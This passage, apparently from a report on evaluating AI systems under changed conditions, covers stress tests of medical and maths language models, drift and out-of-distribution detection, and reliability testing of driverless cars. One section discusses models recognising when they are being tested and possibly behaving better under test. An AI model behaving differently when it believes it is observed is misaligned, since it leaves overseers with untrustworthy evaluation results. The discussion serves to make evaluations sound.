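More recent work has not removed the limit. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this kind and found that they failed when a misleading feature closely tracked the right answer in some groups. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that return a short list of possible answers instead of one. It proves that, if inputs and outcomes can both change freely, unlabelled data cannot guarantee that, for every class, the list will contain the right answer as often as promised.

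Estimates from unlabelled data are therefore useful as an early warning and for deciding which images experts should examine first. To measure the error rate, the hospital needs a random sample of its new images with reliable diagnoses.

### Stress tests of language models in medicine

Language models accept almost any text, and often images, so testers can change the wording, the layout or the amount of information. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which scored well or were popular at the time. The questions, from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), combined a short patient description with one or more medical images and offered five possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each change.

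| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed from all questions | 80.9 to 67.6 | 80.0 to 65.0 |
| Images removed from 175 questions that need them | 66.3 to 37.7 | 67.4 to 37.1 |
| Answers reordered as well, still without images | 37.7 to 32.0 | 37.1 to 33.1 |
| Image replaced so that another answer becomes right (40 questions) | 83.3 to 51.7 | 80.8 to 47.5 |

Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions without the images, so a score of 37%, compared with 20% for guessing, suggests that the models had seen some of the questions in training or could tell which answers were usually right. With the images present, reordering the answers did not lower scores, and GPT-5's rose slightly. The last test is the most worrying for a hospital because the models often failed to change their answer when the evidence changed. But it used only 40 questions, and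 some of the replacement images may have been harder to read.

The lowest score in the second test may reflect the safest behaviour. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer. If a hospital's computer fails to attach an X-ray, the doctor needs the model to refuse. The buyer should therefore decide before a stress test what the right output is when information is missing, instead of only counting correct answers.

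Multiple-choice questions also give a model help it would not get in a clinic. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong answers with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. A doctor asking the model for a diagnosis has no list of options to offer, so neither score indicates how well it would do in a clinic.

### Altered questions in mathematics and programming

Mathematics is convenient for stress tests because a tester can change a question and still know the right answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews earlier work of this kind. In one study from 2024, adding one sentence that only seemed relevant cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 65%. Changing the order of facts in logic problems cut accuracy by more than 30%. Tests with newly written questions suggested that part of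 the drop occurred because models had memorised the originals.

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a difficult American school competition and disguised them in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the letters in each word, wrote the text in a zigzag, or alternated its words with those of another problem. They always explained the rule, and a person could undo it with pen and paper. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Five models that anyone can download did much worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised problems.

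The researchers also gave models several undisguised problems in one session and scored only the last. The downloadable models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. A hospital that tests a model on one patient's notes at a time, then runs a whole ward's notes through a single session, could therefore get more errors than it found in testing.

Ordinary typing errors can reduce accuracy more than elaborately disguising a problem's text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard mistakes reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in the mode that reasons at length before answering. This was the largest loss of any leading model in the study, although this mode was about as accurate as the standard one on clean text. Each test used only 100 questions, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The disguised problems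 came with an explanation of how the text had been altered, but a system reading a nurse's notes would get no such explanation of the typing errors.

The tests with computer programs separated two leading models more sharply. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* altered the programs' inputs, and GPT-5.2's score fell 19.52 points from 99.12%, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. But some changes do almost no harm to recent models. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with steps missing or unnecessary steps added. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99% right with or without the changes, and several other recent models were just as steady.

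Testing in unfamiliar languages is more practical for many buyers. MMLU-ProX (2025), a benchmark that puts the same 11,829 questions to models in 29 languages, found performance gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. A Welsh hospital could have translators translate 200 English discharge letters into Welsh, then check whether the model's summaries omit more in Welsh. The test should also include letters that staff originally wrote in Welsh, because translations tend to be tidier than everyday writing.

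### A score belongs to a configuration

A commercial language model comes with other software, called the harness, that prepares its inputs, stores its notes and sends its answers on. Changing the harness can alter a test result as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games with no instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

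Both scores are genuine. The Foundation uses the first to compare models from different companies because it tests them all with the same harness. The second is closer to what a buyer would get from a product that includes OpenAI's features. A buyer who connected the model to its own simpler software would have no evidence that the 99.9% figure applied to that setup.

Other settings also affect the results. GPT-5.4 became more vulnerable to typing errors in the mode that reasons at length, and Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it ran past a length limit. A stress test report should therefore record the reasoning mode, the length limits and the harness, as well as the items that make up a fixed version. The buyer should test the same combination that its staff will use.

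### When a model can recognise a test

Using test results to predict how a system will perform in later use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A similar gap can appear in a language model without anyone programming it, because tests have a recognisable style and the model may learn in training to respond to that style differently.

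*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The study measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use.

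If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error in the test result can be large. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test cases and makes a dangerous mistake in 0.5% of those cases, but in 3% of the cases it does not recognise. The average rate measured in the test is 1.5%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate is 3%, twice the measured rate. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not correct the estimate, but it would make the buyer more confident in it.

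The concern is greatest for instructions a model might follow only when observed, such as not accessing certain files. It matters less for tasks where the model is already performing as well as it can, and hardly at all for a simple image classifier. Buyers can reduce the problem by testing on their own past cases, in the format staff use, instead of on exam questions. They can also run the model alongside staff for a few weeks without acting on its answers, and check a random sample afterwards.

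### Whether broader training makes the problem shrink

This may matter less each year, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has already seen blurred photographs, spelling mistakes and dozens of languages, so fewer things are new to it. D'Amour and colleagues' results give this view some support. They compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other pictures. The table shows average accuracy. The damaged pictures are at the highest level of damage, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

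| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT gained 10 points on ordinary pictures and more than 35 on three of the four kinds of damage. It was also a bigger network, so the extra training pictures may not account for the whole gain. It still got about half of the blurred pictures wrong, and the performance of copies that differed only in the final stage of training varied far more on damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

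Miller and colleagues found that broad training helps more on some tasks than on others. Networks first trained on ImageNet did better on photographs of wild animals from new camera positions than their ordinary accuracy would predict. On satellite images, these networks were more accurate, but they lost as much accuracy in new conditions as other networks with the same ordinary score. The researchers suggested that ImageNet helps with animals because it shows objects from many angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

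The same reasoning suggests that commercial models will remain weak on material that is rare on the internet. Blur, snow and misspelt words are common there, and the best recent models handle many of these changes well. A new kind of radar, a hospital's own abbreviations or an enemy's latest camouflage may hardly appear there. A leading model can also be weak in a subject it has seen a great deal of. GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points when program inputs were altered, a weakness that its ordinary score of 99.12% did not reveal.

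## Detecting that conditions have changed

Stress tests take place before a system goes into use, and they cover only the changes that testers thought of. A buyer would also like a warning if other changes turn up later, which involves two tasks. One is to flag a single unfamiliar input, such as an X-ray of a patient with a rare metal implant, before anyone acts on the system's answer. The other is to notice that a whole stream of inputs has drifted, for example because a hospital's patients are older than they were last year. A check on single images could miss this drift because each X-ray may look ordinary.

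### Scores for a single input

Most detectors give each input a number and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The simplest uses the model's own confidence. A classifier with K possible answers first calculates a raw score for each one, called a logit. It then converts the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

A classifier's confidence score is the largest probability it assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this score tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs and for mistakes. But the score is not a reliable estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In one of the paper's experiments, a network that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

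Even so, the noise usually scored lower than real digits did. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the AUROC for the noise was 0.90. The score worked less well on inputs that were only slightly unfamiliar. For a program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

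The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that the confidence score discards:

E = −log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

Suppose one image produces logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another produces 5, −3 and −4. The gaps are the same, so the confidence is 99.95% for both, but the energies are about −10 and −5. Training pushes the energy of familiar inputs down, so the second image is more likely to be unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared the two scores on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Each threshold accepted 95% of familiar photographs. On average over six collections of unfamiliar pictures, the confidence score missed 51% of them and the energy score missed 33%. On two of the six, however, the energy score had a slightly lower AUROC.

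A third approach looks inside the network. Just before it calculates the logits, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

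Here z is the input's list of features, μ is the average list for one class in the training data, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to differences where the training data vary little. For example, if two unrelated features typically vary by 1 unit and 10 units, being 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

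Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on the same kind of small photographs by showing it pictures of house numbers. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the confidence score detected 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance detected 55%. The distance detected 96% after they combined measurements from several layers of the network and slightly altered each picture before measuring it.

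### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It misses 30 unfamiliar X-rays and gives 70 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight is real. Most alarms are false because unfamiliar X-rays are rare, as guns were among the people the weapons scanners checked in the subway. The AUROC is unaffected by how rare the unfamiliar inputs are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended also reporting a second measure that takes this into account.

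The hospital could choose a stricter threshold. If the detector then wrongly flagged 1% of familiar X-rays but caught only 40% of unfamiliar ones, it would give 40 true alarms and 99 false ones. The staff would trust the alarms more, but 60 unfamiliar X-rays would go undetected.

A catch rate of 70% is close to what the energy score achieved on small photographs, but it may be too optimistic for harder tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection that Lohn used. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At that miss rate, the hospital would get fewer than 40 true alarms alongside the 495 false ones.

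### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve this problem. The confidence score measures the model's uncertainty among its known answers, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution from the training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn what aeroplanes look like.

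They showed this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so their features almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The confidence score also has the opposite problem, because a model can be unsure which object to name in a familiar photograph that contains several. When the researchers used the score to tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

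Larger models reduce these errors only slowly. To find out how much error would remain with any formula, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a separate program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which gave it information a real detector would not have. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the program's AUROC on the hardest pictures was below 0.95. Real detectors did worse because they rely on assumptions about which features matter.

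Several popular remedies also had drawbacks in their experiments. One is to train the model to report low confidence on examples of unfamiliar inputs. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but cut the model's accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. Another is to add an "anything else" answer. A network trained to give this answer for cups and skyscrapers correctly gave it for bottles and cans, but not for hamsters and mice, which looked more like the porcupines it had been trained to recognize.

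A hospital buying software to read X-rays wants it to read a slightly grainy image correctly, so developers train networks to give the same answer whether an image is sharp or grainy. But the better this training works, the harder it is for the hospital to tell from the answers that its images have changed.

The criticism is weaker if the buyer wants to know whether an answer is wrong, regardless of where the input came from. If software reads X-rays from a new machine correctly, the buyer doesn't need an alarm. The confidence score is reasonably good at finding mistakes on familiar inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on three sets of images, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.87 and 0.97. It misses mistakes the software makes with high confidence, and those are the ones a busy doctor is least likely to question.

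Later work suggests using two scores together. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding a model's own mistakes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, therefore accept an answer only if the input looks familiar on one score and the model is confident on another. On a standard set of benchmarks, this worked better than a single score. The improvement was considerable for inputs very unlike the training data, but marginal for similar ones. This limits the method's value to a hospital, which is much more likely to receive chest X-rays from a new machine than images unrelated to medicine.

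### Why no detector can catch everything

Some changes do not appear in the inputs. If the pickup trucks in aerial photographs start to carry troops instead of farmers, the photographs look the same but the right answer changes. A detector that monitors only the photographs cannot detect this.

Even when the inputs do change, a detector trained only on familiar examples has to guess what unfamiliar ones will look like. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

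p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

Familiar examples help a developer estimate the denominator of this ratio but not the numerator, so even a perfect model of familiar inputs would not be a perfect detector. Li, Lu and colleagues found cases where a worse model of the familiar data was a better detector.

Mathematicians have studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one class of problems, this is possible only if the algorithm can choose from practically every possible way of labelling the inputs. No network of realistic size can represent that many labellings of images. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and say that detection works reasonably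 well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary between problems, rather than having one limit for all of them. This makes detection look more feasible, but a buyer with a particular problem still would not know in advance how much data is enough.

### Noticing that a stream has drifted

Detecting drift is easier in one respect, because a buyer can compare thousands of inputs at once. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which compares a sample of recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

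An X-ray contains millions of pixels, too many to compare one by one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers first. The best method overall was to use the probabilities that the classifier already calculates. For each possible answer, they found the largest gap between the two samples,

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of images to which the classifier gave that answer a probability of z or less. With ten possible answers, this means ten tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or below, each test raises an alarm only if its own chance of a false alarm is below 0.5%.

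If the system returns only its answers, a tester can still count them. Suppose X-ray software labelled 100 of 1,000 images abnormal in the reference sample, and labels 140 of the latest 1,000 abnormal. If nothing had changed, the best estimate would be 120 abnormal and 880 normal in each sample. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E):

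X² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2 × (20² / 120) + 2 × (20² / 880) ≈ 7.6.

The test raises an alarm when X² exceeds 3.84, which would happen only 5% of the time if the rate of abnormal images had not changed. With 10 abnormal images in the first 100 and 14 in the latest 100, X² would be about 0.76, so the test would not raise an alarm.

A third method, which does not use the system, is to train a separate classifier to tell old images from new ones and then test it on images held back from training. If the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, the images have changed. Rabanser and colleagues tried all three methods on simulated changes to pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The table shows the share of changes that each method detected.

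| New images | All probabilities | Answers only | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 67% |

A buyer who sees only the answers therefore needs far more images to detect the same changes. Detection rates also varied widely around the averages. With 10,000 images, the first method always detected heavy noise but detected faint noise only 10% of the time. A buyer who only counts answers can also miss a serious change. If a new machine hides 20 real abnormalities and makes 20 healthy lungs look diseased, the number of abnormal results stays the same.

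The tests can also detect harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because people had written their sixes at a slightly different angle. The classifier still read them well. In another experiment, the test detected that objects had been photographed from new angles, which did not reduce accuracy either. With enough data, a test will detect almost any difference, so an alarm justifies investigation but does not prove that the system has got worse.

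To tell whether a change is harmful, the researchers used the separate classifier to pick out the new images least like the old ones, then compared the system's answers on those images with the correct ones, so they needed correct answers for only a small fraction of the images. A hospital could do the same by asking a radiologist to read the 50 X-rays from the past month that differ most from earlier ones. This would show whether the system works on the new images, though its error rate on them would not be its overall error rate.

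### Testing every day without constant false alarms

A hospital that ran a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would get about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in 30 days would be 79%. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence over time.

Suppose X-ray software normally labels 10% of images abnormal, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 15%. The hospital starts with a score W of 1. It multiplies W by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, after each abnormal result, and by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, after each normal result. It raises an alarm if W reaches 20. If the rate stays at 10%, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. If the rate is 15% from the start, W reaches 20 after about 250 images on average.

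The score is slower to react if the change comes later. After 1,000 images at the normal rate, W would typically have fallen to about 0.00002, and it would need about 900 images at the higher rate to get back to 1. Factory inspectors solved this problem in the 1950s with a method called CUSUM, which resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the hospital can control how often. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, false alarms would be at least 10,000 images apart on average, and the test would detect a rise to 15% within roughly 700 images.

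These figures assume that each image is independent of the last, which isn't true of consecutive video frames or of images from patients who arrive together in a flu outbreak. Rabanser and colleagues left sequential testing to future work partly because of this dependence. The hospital also has to decide in advance what change to look for. This test, designed to detect a rise to 15%, would need more than 6,000 images on average to detect a rise to 12%.

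The National Academies describe detecting gradual changes as a major challenge. A hospital that compares each month with the month before could miss a rise from 10% to 20% over two years, because no single step would be large. It should keep a fixed reference sample from the period when it tested the system. Sudden changes are easier to see, such as the rise in alerts from a commercial sepsis alarm at the start of the pandemic.

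### What a buyer can do without access to the model

The most accurate methods tend to need information that commercial developers keep to themselves.

| Method | What it needs from the model | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Probability of the chosen answer | Familiar inputs, to set the threshold |
| Energy score | Logits | Familiar inputs, to set the threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Labelled training data |
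| Two-sample test on probabilities | Probability of every answer | Reference sample |
| Two-sample test on answers | Answers only | Reference sample |
| Separate classifier | Nothing | Old and new inputs |
| Sequential test on answers | Answers only | Expected rate of each answer |

A buyer that sees only the system's answers can still use the last three methods, which detect drift but do not flag single inputs. To flag single inputs, the buyer could calculate features with a model it controls and measure how far each new input lies from a reference sample. The commercial model may rely on different features. But the buyer can use the inputs from its own acceptance tests as the reference sample, so an alarm means that an input looks unlike anything in those tests. This is more useful to the buyer than knowing that the input looks unlike the developer's training data.

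Simple checks can also catch many problems. A program can reject an X-ray if the file is labeled as a knee, if the image is almost entirely black, or if it came from a machine that was not part of the tests. These rules do not depend on what a network learned, and staff can see exactly why an image failed.

The buyer should test the detector as well as the model. The National Academies recommend that military testers deliberately make a model fail and check that the monitoring system detects the failure. A hospital could mix 100 unusual X-rays into an ordinary week's images, then count how many of them the detector flags and how many ordinary images it flags by mistake.

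### Language models

Buyers of a commercial language model cannot compare their inputs with its unpublished training data, so many look instead for signs of uncertainty in its output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and some commercial interfaces return these probabilities. But they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may give a high total probability to a patient having had a heart attack but split it between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

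One way round this is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how much they disagree. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the disagreement, called semantic entropy, is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Suppose a doctor's software queries a model ten times for a drug dose. If all ten answers are 5 mg, H is 0. If eight are 5 mg and two are 50 mg, H is 0.5, and the software could send the question to a pharmacist. This method works through an ordinary interface but costs ten times as much as a single query. It can also miss errors, because a model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it ten times, giving an H of 0.

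Confidence scores have also performed badly at detecting unfamiliar text. Li, Lu and colleagues trained BART, an older and much smaller language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on familiar material. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar sentence pairs, the scores missed more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, about the same as flagging pairs at random. That collection poses the same kind of question, so BART may have answered many of its pairs correctly, and its high confidence may have been justified. This explanation is less plausible for a collection with a different task, where the scores still missed more than 92% of the pairs.

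A language model's output can drift because the text it receives has changed or because the model itself has changed. Rerunning the fixed set of test cases at intervals helps a buyer tell which. Suppose the discharge summaries that a model writes for a Welsh hospital suddenly become shorter. If its summaries of the test letters have become shorter too, the developer has probably changed the model or the software around it. If they have not, the hospital should look at the incoming letters. It could track their length, the share in Welsh and the share that the model refuses to summarise, or train a separate classifier to tell this month's letters from last year's. Because a language model can summarise the same letter differently each time, the hospital should run each test letter several times before concluding that the model has changed.

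### Why an alarm needs a safe fallback

Lohn made two objections to relying on detection. First, knowing that an input is unfamiliar does little to predict how well the system will handle it. Second, an alarm is directly useful only if the system has something safe to do next. Driver-assistance software can hand control to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel has nobody to take over, so it must decide whether to swerve or stay on course even when its camera image is unfamiliar.

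Stress tests partly address his point about performance. If a port has measured how often its boat detector errs in fog, it knows what error rate to expect when an alarm identifies fog. It has no such estimate for a condition that nobody has tested. Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the equipment and people around the model, and can change from one minute to the next.

An airliner might use a camera and a neural network to find the runway, with a detector to warn the pilots when conditions have changed. The aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but the pilots can usually abandon the landing, climb away and use other instruments or another airport. This works as long as the warning comes early. At a landing speed of about 70 metres a second, the aircraft covers 700 metres if the pilots take ten seconds to react. False alarms are also a serious problem. If the network examined ten pictures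 a second and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designers could require several flagged pictures in a row, but this would also delay real alarms.

A tool that sorts X-rays has a better fallback, because a radiologist can read any image the detector flags. In the example with 10,000 X-rays, radiologists would do 495 unnecessary readings to catch 70 unfamiliar images, which may well be worth it. But the fallback fails if too many alarms arrive at once. If the hospital replaced its X-ray machine and every image became unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 7,000 of the 10,000 images instead of 565, and miss the other 3,000. If the hospital had cut its radiologists' hours because the software worked so well, they could not read all the flagged images.

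A drone out of radio contact cannot ask an operator what to do when conditions change. If it is only taking photographs, it can fly home or land, and the worst likely result is the loss of the drone. If it is choosing targets, holding fire protects bystanders but may leave the soldiers who depend on it exposed. An enemy who learned that unfamiliar sights make the drone hold fire could create them on purpose, for instance by painting vehicles in odd patterns.

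Some systems can respond to an alarm without stopping. Lohn suggests that a vehicle whose camera has become unreliable could rely more on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The vehicle then depends on fewer sensors, so this helps less if the camera is often unreliable or if the same conditions affect the other sensors. Heavy snow, for example, can degrade both a camera and a lidar.

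## Driverless cars and the amount of testing needed to show rare failure

A driverless car cannot hand control to a driver when conditions change, so a city needs evidence that the car seldom fails before allowing it on the streets. The worst failures are hard to measure because they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research institute RAND, reports that US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

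### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability q on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures may have a good system or a bad one that was lucky. By convention, testers rule out any q that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest q that they can't rule out satisfies

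(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3 / n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A nuclear plant would therefore need about 300 staged fires to show that its fire watch is 99% reliable, and a claim of SIL 1 requires about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

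Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. To show that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than US traffic did in 2013, a company would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the distance would rise to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

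Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company could show in under 4 million miles that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, if the cars injured nobody in that distance.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the standard IEC 61508 attaches to this kind of calculation. The tests must contain the same mix of situations as real use, each test must be independent of the others, and the testers must notice every failure. Tests of the computerized protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England came close to meeting these conditions. The system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so one test does not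 affect the next, and the right response is nearly always to shut down the reactor. A car on a busy street has no such reset, and people can disagree about whether it did the right thing.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The death rate per mile is high by the standards of aviation, which commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophe over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

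*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long it would take to test software that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its average time between failures would be 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, then extended it to the target rate. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

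One exception is a system that people seldom use but can test quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But somebody also has to check each answer, which can take much longer than producing it. A hospital has this difficulty with X-rays that nobody has diagnosed.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by modeling a tester's beliefs. In their model, if a tester starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then runs it for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester would expect the program to typically run for a million hours before failing only if they had already believed that before testing.

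Such a belief might come from the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has worked on all n of the projects that used it, it has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of working on the next. Ten successes out of ten would therefore leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Very reliable software can still exist. Telephone switches in the US ran for years with less than three minutes of downtime a year, but people learned this only by using them.

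### When the mix of conditions changes

Both results assume that the tests resemble the use. Bishop and Povyakalo studied what happens when they don't.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 test trips without a failure, 300 of them in snow. By the rule of three, the car fails on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. The company then moves the car to a city where 30% of trips are in snow. The 300 snowy tests show only that the car fails on fewer than 1 snowy trip in 100. In the worst case, it fails that often in snow and never in other weather, so its failure rate in the new city would be 30% of 1 in 100, or 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the old bound.

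In general, if p is the share of use that takes place in some condition and n is the number of clean tests in that condition, the 95% bound on the overall failure rate is

3 × (the largest value of p / n).

When the tests have the same mix of conditions as the use, p/n is the same for every condition and the formula reduces to the rule of three. If the company had never tested in snow, n for snow would be zero and the tests would give no bound, because the car might fail on every snowy trip.

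This is a worst case, and the car may be perfectly good in snow. But the company can often remove the doubt with relatively few extra tests, if it adds them where tests are scarce. Here, 8,700 more snowy trips would bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000, while the old mix would require another 870,000 trips. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, only six of which cover one rare situation. If that situation makes up about 10% of use, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 25. Adding 300 tests of that situation lowers the bound to about 2 in 1,000.

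The company also has to define its conditions well. If all 9,000 snowy trips took place in light, dry snow, it would face the same problem when its cars drove through icy slush. For ordinary software, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) proposed adjusting the bound according to how often each part of the code runs, which a tester can count. This would help little with a neural network, because it generally runs the same code on a picture of snow as on a picture of sunshine.

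### Expanding in stages

Driverless car companies cannot drive enough miles in advance to show that failures are rare, so they start with a few cars in easy places and add more cars and harder places if nothing goes wrong. They extend the operational design domain (ODD) one step at a time, so each stage provides evidence for the next.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, worked out the mathematics of relying on past safe operation in this way. A simplified version shows how it combines earlier evidence with road experience. Suppose that before launch, engineers have good reason to be 90% confident that the car will practically never cause a death, perhaps from its design, simulations and supervised driving. They know nothing about the other 10% of possibilities, where the failure rate q could be anything. If θ is the 90%, then after n trips without a death,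 the chance of a death in the next m trips is

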